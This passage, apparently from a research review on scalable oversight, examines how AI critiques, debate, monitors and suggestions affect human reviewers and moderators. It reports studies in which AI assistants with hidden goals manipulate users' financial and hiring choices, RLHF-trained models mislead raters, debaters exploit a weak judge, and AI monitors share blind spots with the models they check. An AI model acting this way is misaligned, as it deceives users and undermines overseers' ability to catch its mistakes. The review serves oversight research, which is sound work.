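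None of these tools was designed to reduce exposure, and none of the three studies measured it. Highlights draw moderators' attention to the most abusive words. Hints that let moderators skip harmless footage could, like routing, increase the proportion of violence in what they watch.

### Why moderators held up better

| Study | Reviewers and task | Speed with help | Judgement with help |
|---|---|---|---|
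| Schroeder and colleagues | Crowdworkers, 20 labels | No faster | Much closer to the model |
| Choi and colleagues | Four policy experts, 20 topics | More than twice as fast | Much closer to the model |
| Akter and colleagues | Six education analysts, 13 topics | Faster only with a warning | Closer to the model, even with a warning |
| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 moderators, one policy decision per post | 7.4% faster | No significant change in accuracy |
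| Thomas and colleagues | Google reviewers, more than 20 policies | No significant change | Higher precision and recall |
| Deodhar and colleagues | Google video moderators, granular policies | Faster on long videos | Higher precision and recall |

Unlike the other participants, the moderators had training and experience in the task, and they applied written rules to decide whether something was a violation. The crowdworkers and policy experts had to choose among many overlapping themes, where several answers were defensible and a plausible suggestion was hard to reject.

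The form of the help may matter as much. A highlighted phrase, like a written critique, gives the moderator something specific to check, and a moderator who reads the phrase in context can see whether it attacks anyone. With a bare label such as "health education and support", the moderator has to check the whole quote. Highlights alone may not stop suggestions from swaying judgements, because Choi's experts also saw suggestions as highlighted passages with a topic name attached, and their judgements still moved towards the model's.

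The moderators in the moderation studies had experience, clear rules and visible evidence, so it is impossible to tell which of these protected their judgement. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations of hateful posts sometimes persuaded crowdworkers to change their minds, which suggests that training matters. The studies with moderators mainly measured accuracy, while those with themes mainly measured agreement with the model, so the contrast may be less sharp than it appears in the table.

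### When there is no single right answer

A shift towards the model's label can be a correction, since people overlook things, especially in large batches. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what sentences reveal about their speakers, had people recheck cases where their routine labels differed from a model's. The routine labels were nearly always right when they named an attribute, but for many attributes they had missed about half of the examples. For instance, people had overlooked that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker. Because these were cases of disagreement, people probably miss far fewer examples overall. People saw the model's output only after making their own first judgement.

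Thomas and colleagues found something similar when they reread 400 comments on which a model and Google's reviewers disagreed. On hate speech, they sided with the model in 49% of cases and with the reviewers in 43%. On harassment, extremism and election misinformation, they sided with the reviewers more often. The researchers were not trained in applying the policies, so their verdicts aren't final either, but the original human label was clearly not always right.

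Some of the shift in the New York experiment may therefore have been an improvement. Without help, participants often disagreed with one another, and the majority view of five novices is an unreliable standard for judging accuracy. Other researchers could investigate this using the data Schroeder and colleagues have released, by comparing the people who saw GPT-4's suggestions with those who saw Llama's. If the suggestions mainly reminded people of labels they had missed, the two groups should have ended up with similar labels. If each group moved towards its own model's labels where the two models differed, the suggestions were swaying them.

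Informed people will still disagree on some questions after reading carefully. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports agreement of only 0.50 between people labelling tweets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and notes that the line between hateful and offensive is often ambiguous. A platform still has to keep or remove each post. Following the model's judgement could make its decisions more consistent, which is fairer to users than having the outcome depend on who reviews their posts. But the model's judgement then becomes the rule in borderline cases, although nobody at the platform may have chosen that rule.

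Consistent labels can also hide disagreement that the platform needs to know about. Suppose 30% of reviewers would recognise a comment as hateful because they know a slur that the others don't. If five reviewers judge it independently, the chance that at least one objects is 83%. If a model suggests "harmless" and half of those who would have objected accept the suggestion, the chance falls to 56%. A majority would probably keep the comment in both cases, but a single objection could prompt someone to look up the word.

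The loss is hard to notice because agreement between reviewers normally counts as a sign of quality. Among the education analysts, agreement rose from 0.57 without suggestions to 0.71 with them, which in an ordinary audit would look like the result of better training or clearer rules. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* assumes three independent reviewers per tweet because people disagree so often. If all three see the same suggested label, the platform gets fewer than three independent opinions.

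## Do AI-written critiques help people find faults in AI output?

AI-written critiques generally help people find more faults, but the model pointed out most of the extra faults. People rarely add faults that the model missed, and a critique may lead them to search less. Most of the research comes from work on scalable oversight, and none of the studies below tested whether critiques can spare reviewers harmful material.

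### Confirming is easier than finding

Suppose a 300-line program lets any user delete other people's files because line 212 skips a permission check. A reviewer working alone may read the whole program and miss the fault, but can confirm it in a minute if told to look at line 212. A critic, meaning a model that writes critiques, can therefore be useful even if it finds fewer faults than the reviewer, as long as it finds some that the reviewer misses.

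If a reviewer alone finds a share *h* of the faults, the critic points out a share *c*, and the reviewer confirms a share *v* of what it points out, together they catch

*h* + (1 − *h*)*cv*

If a reviewer finds 50% of faults alone, and an AI critic points out 40% of all faults, of which the reviewer confirms 90%, the reviewer would catch 68% in total. This estimate assumes that the critic is as likely to point out faults the reviewer would miss as faults the reviewer would find, and that the reviewer searches as hard as before. If both find the same obvious faults, the critique adds little. A reviewer who only checks the critic's list would catch 36%, less than the 50% found alone.

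Some faults are also hard to confirm. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist thought a criticism of a paper's code was correct but could not be certain without reading all the code. Another checked a criticism with a second AI tool, which still meant trusting a model.

A criticism that is easy to confirm doesn't help if nobody checks it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, using AI models as the judges. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge could have confirmed this by tracing a few lines of code. Instead, it described a special rule for zero that the program didn't contain and confidently rejected the objection.

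Adding a critic improved an AI judge's verdicts by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made almost no difference in the other two. In those two pairs, the critic was little better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer less often when it had a critique. People may behave differently from AI judges, but a company could test its own reviewers and critic for both problems.

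### Early critics of summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Reviewers wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could, alone or with up to eight model-written criticisms that they could adopt with a click. They found about 50% more criticisms with this help than without it.

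Some of the extra criticisms could have been mistaken, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The share of criticisms that the summary's writer judged valid was almost the same (73% and 71%), so reviewers do not seem to have accepted many more bad ones. But the largest increase was in minor faults, and reviewers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

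Finding more faults may not improve the final judgement much. According to *ai written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a commentary on the Alignment Forum, the researchers also tested whether critiques made people's overall evaluations faster and more accurate. The effects were small, and the researchers left these results out of the paper. Their measurements suggested that models could sometimes recognise a poor summary without explaining what was wrong with it, so in those cases the critique would not help the reviewer.

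Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT on code that ChatGPT had written. The training had four main steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had found it during a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
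2. The contractors rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Inserting the bugs gave the contractors at least one fault they were sure of, so they could tell when a critique missed it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

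Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases when the code contained naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% when the bugs had been inserted. The contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. But a person had already caught the natural errors, so the 63% figure doesn't show how CriticGPT would do on natural errors that people overlook.

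The critic also found problems in chatbot answers, mostly without code, that a first rater had called flawless. People who reviewed a flagged answer with the critique lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison is biased in the critic's favour, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and its critiques may have wrongly persuaded some people to lower their ratings.

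### Catching more bugs or inventing fewer

A critic that lists more possible faults is more likely to include the real one, but it also raises more trivial or imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

*r* + *λn*

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and *λ* is a bonus for each passage. Suppose a short critique has a reward model score of 2.0 and comments on two passages, while a longer one has a score of 1.4 and comments on five. With a bonus of 0.1, the short critique has the higher total, 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one does, 2.9 to 2.6. Raising the bonus therefore increases recall but lowers precision. The researchers did not know which balance of the two would be best for training a model.

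Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors who worked without help, but contained more false or trivial complaints.

The contractors often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. Deleting false criticisms is useful, but good oversight also requires people to catch faults the critic misses, and the teams showed no clear gain in doing so.

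*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that people stop searching. In the study, 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted faults, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers given these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone.

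If the developers had searched as hard as before and the critic had noticed different faults, the formula above would give about 69%. GPT-4 may have noticed mostly the faults that developers would have found anyway. Developers who had GPT-4's reviews also seem to have searched less widely. Across all their reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working alone.

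The experiment was small, and its results are compatible with GPT-4's reviews either halving or doubling the odds of finding a fault. Developers with these reviews reported more problems in total (11.8 per program, compared with 7.7), but the additional ones were mostly minor.

In a third condition, the developers received a review, presented as AI-written, that listed every planted fault. They kept nearly all of its comments but saved no time, because they still had to check each one in the code. A critic that finds more faults wouldn't necessarily make reviewing faster.

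### Code review at OpenAI

By late 2025, a critic was checking every proposed code change at OpenAI. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they gave up some recall for precision because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. Unlike CriticGPT, the newer critic can search the whole codebase and run code, which helped it catch more serious faults and raise fewer false alarms.

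In simplified notation, they want the critic to comment only when

*pB* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0

where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *B* is the cost avoided by catching the fault, *V* is the cost of checking the comment, and *F* is the damage done by a false alarm. Suppose a fault would cost 60 minutes to repair later, a comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm causes another 20 minutes of disruption. The comment is then worthwhile if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right.

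A comment about this fault isn't worthwhile if checking it takes an hour, even if it is certain to be right. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz recalled spending an hour on a comment that had looked wrong before discovering that it was right. Experienced engineers hired to evaluate the critic also found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

The company's figures mainly show how developers responded to the comments:

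| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The critic commented on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | How often it raised a concern | How many of the other 64% had faults |
| Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, and after 53% of comments on human-written changes | How often developers acted | Whether the comments were right |
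| More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive | The opinions of developers who reacted | The opinions of everyone else |

The 53% could be higher or lower than the critic's precision. Developers may change the code because a comment is right, or because complying is quicker than investigating. They often had Codex make the change, so the same model could raise a false alarm and then change the code in response. Developers may also ignore a correct comment about something trivial.

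None of these figures measures recall. The researchers tested recall separately, using faults that an earlier code-review model had raised and people had confirmed, so missing a fault that both models and people overlook could not lower the critic's score. This matters because Codex writes and reviews the code, and may overlook the same kinds of fault in both roles.

Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer accepted changes needed repairs later, which would be better evidence of real benefit, but they give no numbers. They also call over-reliance "a serious risk". In the talk, Trębacz said developers were already starting to treat the critic's approval as verification, though monitoring did not suggest this was a major problem yet.

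*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a mid-sized company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review rose just as much, and AI review largely replaced human review. Few people were still checking the code, so the AI's critiques were no longer helping people find faults.

### Newer trials with people

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 participants, most of them experienced data labellers, exam questions that AI models answered better than they did. The participants first answered the questions alone, then judged pairs of AI answers, and later judged them with AI critiques. Most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. With the larger of two models, seeing the answers raised accuracy in maths from 44% to 69%, and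 adding critiques raised it only to 70%. With the smaller model, adding critiques raised accuracy from 53% to 56% in maths and from 59% to 67% in English.

Each test had 64 questions, so critiques added between one and five correct answers in these comparisons. Having the model criticise its own critiques as well lowered accuracy slightly in all three. One round of criticism may help a little, but these results don't support adding more rounds.

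In the most encouraging trial, reported in *LLM Wardens* (2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues had 120 people make decisions with an AI assistant, such as whom to hire or how to invest. In half of the conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with high fees. For some participants, a second, weaker model monitored the conversation and privately warned them of possible manipulation.

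People made the choice the manipulative assistants pushed for 65.4% of the time without warnings and 30.4% with them. With honest assistants, the warnings reduced how often people made the right choice by only 8.6 percentage points, which suggests that they didn't simply make people distrust any assistant. The warnings worked least well in the hiring task, where the second model sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates for manipulation.

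Those false alarms would matter more outside the experiment, where manipulation is presumably rarer. If 10 of 1,000 conversations were manipulative and people reacted as they did in the trial, the warnings would prevent three or four bad decisions and cause about 85 others. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warnings are worthwhile only when at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. This calculation may overstate the harm from false alarms, since some people who refused an honest request for access to their files offered a safer alternative. Even so, a critic needs much higher precision when faults are rare.

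AI assistance has also helped people review human-written documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court filings met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. An assistant that cited passages from the filings saved time and raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Precision generally improved, with no sign of lower recall. The assistant's claims were easier to check than many criticisms of code because the requirements were specific and the evidence was in the documents.

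Showing people evidence may help them more than showing them arguments. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), search results and selected evidence improved people's fact-checking, while a debate between models did not. But participants in *Confirmation Bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) became more confident in an AI system's wrong answers after researching them online.

### One critique, four similar ratings

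People who read the same critique may reach similar verdicts because they have read the same arguments. In a small example from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT write a detailed critique, without a score, of a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. They then asked four researchers to rate the paper based on the critique, with the option of reading the paper itself.

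The four gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, where 5 is just below the acceptance standard and 6 is just above. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored all four near the borderline.

Four ratings of one paper are very weak evidence that the critique brought raters closer together. The researchers chose the paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much, so another four people would probably have agreed more closely even without a critique. The study had no comparison group of new reviewers who read only the paper. The original reviewers also gave their scores after the authors had replied to criticism, an exchange the new raters never saw. Even if the critique did bring the ratings together, nobody knows what the right rating was.

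All four participants found the task easier than an ordinary review. Three thought it improved the quality of their work, while the fourth worried that the critique might be biased. Two never opened the paper and scored it 5 and 6, while the two who opened it both scored it 5. With so few people, the similar scores don't show that reading the paper was unnecessary.

### Critiques of harmful material

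The findings probably apply best to people who check chatbot answers for danger. A rater may not realise that one step in a long answer about chemistry would help someone make a poison, and an AI critic could point it out. Xu and colleagues examined their questions about deceptive AI behaviour and found cases where a model's warning led people to reconsider conduct they would otherwise have dismissed as harmless. Such warnings could improve oversight considerably, but the rater would still read the whole answer.

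Many moderation decisions are harder to confirm than a software bug, which a developer can often confirm by running the program. A moderator can look up whether a number in a username is a neo-Nazi code, but no similar check can settle whether a joke about an ethnic group is hateful. In such cases, a critique is only an argument for one side, and a well-written one may lead a moderator to a worse decision than they would have made alone.

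OpenAI's preference for precision may also be wrong for moderation. Missing a credible threat can do far more harm than raising a false alarm, so by the company's own formula a critic should flag possible violence even when the evidence is fairly uncertain. False alarms would take up moderators' time but expose them to little extra harm, since the posts would be harmless. Too many false alarms could still lead moderators to ignore the critic.

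To check a correct critique, a reviewer has to look at the harmful material. Like Google's hints for video moderators, a critique that gives the time of a stabbing in a long video would save reviewers time, but they would still have to watch the stabbing.

Critiques would reduce exposure much more if people read them in place of the material. None of the studies described here tested this with harmful content. The nearest example is the two people who rated a research paper without opening it. Saunders and colleagues told their reviewers to read only as much of the source text as they needed, but critiques did not noticeably shorten the task.

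A moderator who read only the critique could judge whether its argument sounded plausible but couldn't confirm it, so critiques would lose their advantage over verdicts without explanations. If the critic found nothing wrong, the moderator would have nothing to read, and the model would in effect have cleared the post alone.

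## When do reviewers defer to the system they are checking?

People tend to defer to an AI system when it has more knowledge of the subject than they do and they expect its answers to be right. Help from the same system, or from a closely related model, has mostly failed to correct this. The experiments below used exam questions, factual claims and problems in law and medicine, so it is unclear how well the results apply to violent or hateful material.

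Suppose a chatbot wrongly describes a toxic mixture of cleaning products as harmless, and a rater checks the advice with help from an assistant built on the same chatbot. The rater may accept the advice because the chatbot is usually right about chemistry, or because the assistant defends it well. The assistant may also fail to mention the danger because it has the same gap in its knowledge. A sceptical rater might resist a bad argument, but scepticism wouldn't reveal a danger that neither system recognises.

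### Expecting the system to be right

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants had relevant expertise.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions alone, then again after questioning GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They knew the model was right most of the time, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that it answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying the model's answers, which were 75% accurate.

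They were a little more sceptical when the model was wrong, but on average they still moved towards its answer. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by an average of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

Each participant had one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, fewer than the 96 or so expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 12 others, the person had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant, already knew the answer, asked someone else or learned nothing useful. The other 40, about a fifth of all participants, noticed contradictions in the model's replies or worked out the answer from them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work against a model that is consistently wrong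 or good at deceiving people.

Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other half and did better on the questions the model got wrong. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the improvement in accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The better results on questions the model got wrong are promising, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

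The second study gave people more time and let them search the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of research. Half of the freelancers also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

People given the list of questions scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Copying GPT-4's answers would have scored 75% and saved each person about 16 hours. The list didn't help people catch wrong answers, and it made them less inclined to trust right ones. Experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help a non-expert.

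People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. Later participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but they still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who finds that two of GPT-4's supporting claims are true may trust its conclusion more, even though the mistake is in a third claim.

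Hiding the system's answer might not prevent deference if reviewers can guess it. For example, someone testing whether a model is truthful about its own safety may start out believing the model because it is reliable on other subjects. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy", but they did not test it separately.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), people answered multiple-choice exam questions with a chatbot's help. They got 75.4% right, compared with 57.2% without help and 65.6% for the model alone at its best. This seemed to show that people using a model could outperform it, partly by questioning it carefully.

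Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that the longer ones were less successful. People who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached the wrong one. In a replication by Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest, which requires no skill at checking.

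A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. With four options per question, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did without help. The model also scored 57.2% when the researchers simply asked it each question. If people answer the 43% they know and copy the model on the other 57%, they should score

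0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

or 75.6%, almost exactly what they achieved. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model does as well on questions people can't answer as on the others. But it shows that people can beat both their own score and the model's without catching a single mistake.

Conversation length is weaker evidence, since people probably talk longer about harder questions. The pattern also didn't appear in Bowman's second task, which involved questions about long stories. People scored 76.8% on that task with the model's help and 48.6% without it, while the model alone scored 66.9%, so some people may have been doing more than deferring.

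If people were mostly deferring, their advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know. Moderators who understand local slang may keep that advantage for some time, though raters checking advice on advanced chemistry may never have had it.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

Researchers often study persuasion by giving an adviser the right answer to defend half the time and the wrong answer the other half. A judge who doesn't know which one the adviser has then decides whether to accept it. The judge's accuracy is the average of how often they accept right answers and how often they resist wrong ones.

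Suppose an adviser is right half the time, and judges accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Because they correctly reject the other 60% of wrong answers, their accuracy is 70%. If a more persuasive adviser raises those acceptance rates to 90% and 65%, accuracy falls to 62.5%. More persuasive arguments therefore make judges less accurate when they raise acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones.

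Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested an AI judge on questions about stories it couldn't read. They made its advisers more persuasive by generating many arguments and selecting the ones a second model rated most convincing. This helped advisers with wrong answers more than those with right answers, and the judge's accuracy fell. In a separate part of the study, advisers with wrong answers also misled many people.

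In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), published three months earlier, AI advisers had been much worse at misleading judges. They argued for wrong answers so badly that judges were right more often when the adviser was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%). Human advisers with wrong answers deceived judges 40% of the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about Covid-19 before and after talking to GPT-4o. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. The table shows how the 448 conversations ended.

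| Person's first answer | Answer the adviser defended | Conversations | Person right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

When the adviser disagreed with them, 75% of people who were wrong changed their answer, compared with 51% of people who were right. But people were usually right to begin with, so advisers led them to switch from right to wrong about 71 times and from wrong to right about 62 times. Overall accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

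A stronger adviser didn't help either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. Accuracy was 51.3% before the conversation and 48.8% after it. In a separate group that read a debate between two advisers, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. But that group started much lower, and the final nine-point gap between the groups could be due to chance. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 80 people in the conversation group and 92 in the debate group.

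Advisers in these experiments defend wrong answers half the time, far more often than a good model makes mistakes. But their arguments for those answers may be less convincing than those of a model that is actually mistaken. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour, at least when another model is the judge.

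In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advisers with an assigned answer made false statements in 51% of conversations, about as often as human advisers did (49%). Only 1.4% of all conversations contained misleading but technically true statements without any false ones. A reviewer with reliable sources could therefore expose many bad arguments by checking the facts.

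Fact-checking would not expose every misleading argument. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a model to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information. This model was less persuasive than one arguing against the theories, but people's belief in them still rose somewhat, apparently because the model selected suggestive facts and left out the context.

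Ordinary explanations can mislead people too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was very high when explanations gave only reasons for the model's answer, and lowest when they gave reasons for and against it.

### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, because raters can reward only what seems right to them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that after such training, people accepted more wrong answers even though the model had not become more accurate. How much this happens in practice is less certain now than it seemed then.

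Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in that experiment. The model had to answer questions about stories, but the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, wasn't given the stories. Training could therefore do little to make the model's answers more accurate, though it could still make them more convincing.

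When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the original setups and did not redo the tests with people. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, so their result mainly casts doubt on the size of the effect.

Later work has looked for training methods that reduce the problem. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training models to debate, compared with ordinary training on feedback from an AI judge, makes them less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly. In another experiment they cite, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in maths, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

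### When the helper has the same blind spots

A helper can be honest and accurate and still miss most of a system's mistakes if it makes the same ones. Suppose a system and its helper each misjudge 10% of 1,000 answers as safe or unsafe. If *e* is their error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share they both get wrong is

*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for online shopping, measured this correlation between AI judges. It averaged 0.34 between models from different families and 0.53 between models from the same family. The table applies these values to the 1,000 answers.

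| Relationship between system and helper | Correlation | Errors the helper catches | Errors both make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Different model families | 0.34 | 59 | 41 |
| Same model family | 0.53 | 42 | 58 |
| Identical mistakes | 1 | 0 | 100 |

The helper is right 90% of the time in every row, so testing the helper alone would not reveal the difference. The correlations could differ between shopping labels and dangerous chatbot answers.

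Different models also make many of the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

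Shared mistakes distort the verdicts when one model judges another, because an AI judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that all nine AI judges they tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

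Accurate models often agree even when they don't share blind spots. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree on 82%. To find shared blind spots, developers therefore have to compare the cases the models get wrong. Goel and colleagues did this and found that mistakes had become more alike as models improved.

Faulty tests may cause some of this overlap. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will seem to make the same mistake. This could help explain why more accurate models appear to share more errors.

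Adding AI judges to a panel helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The panel in *SynthAVE* did beat each of its members, so a panel can still be worthwhile if its models differ enough.

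The risk of deference is greatest when a developer uses one model for several jobs, as OpenAI does when Codex both writes and reviews code. A person may notice problems the models miss, but is less likely to look for them after several models have approved an answer.

### When deferring is the sensible choice

If a model is right more often than the reviewer, deferring to it is usually the best way to be right. Participants in Recchia's first study lost about four points of accuracy by not doing so. A reviewer who defers is not necessarily lazy or gullible, but one who always defers catches none of the mistakes the check is meant to find.

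The same study shows how disagreement can be useful even when the reviewer is often wrong. Participants rejected the model's answer on about 175 of the 768 questions. They were right on 72 and wrong on about 103, so letting them overrule the model lowered accuracy. If an expert who always found the right answer had decided those 175 questions instead, accuracy would have risen from 75% to 84%. A random sample of 175 questions would have contained only about 44 of the model's mistakes, compared with the 72 that participants caught.

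Reviewers have more reason to defer as models improve. Suppose a model is right on 990 of 1,000 answers, and a reviewer who judges independently is right 90% of the time. The reviewer would object to nine of the model's ten mistakes, but also to 99 of its right answers. Only about 8% of these objections would be correct, so dropping them all would raise the reviewer's overall accuracy from 90% to 99%. But all ten mistakes would then get through.

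An employer who wants to catch those mistakes therefore shouldn't reward reviewers only for being right. Rewarding them for confidence that matches their accuracy could have the same drawback. In Recchia's first study, people who had not read arguments for both answers did better on a standard measure of that match. The researchers think these people did better because they trusted a model that was usually right.

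Investigating 108 objections to find nine mistakes could easily be worthwhile if one of the mistakes was a chatbot telling people that a toxic mixture is harmless, but it would be wasteful if all nine were trivial.

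## Which forms of help leave the reviewer's judgement independent?

The form of help with the best record is showing reviewers the evidence a model has found without its verdict. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the model's view also preserves an independent judgement, provided someone saves their first answer. But neither design spares reviewers much harmful material, because judging independently usually means looking at the original.

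### Evidence without a verdict

The most detailed test comes from Google DeepMind. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked crowdworkers and a fact-checking model to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for users. They treated the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the right answer.

The model split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

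The model alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers then gave people the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 62% or lower. The model got 60.5% of these right, while the raters' majority verdict was right on about 71%. Using people's verdicts for the 280 and the model's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the true gain is probably a little smaller.

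Next they varied what people saw, using ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help. Eight saw different selections from the model's output, ranging from search results alone to everything, including its confidence. The last group saw two complete arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. The table shows how individuals in five of the groups did on the 280 sentences.

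| What people saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
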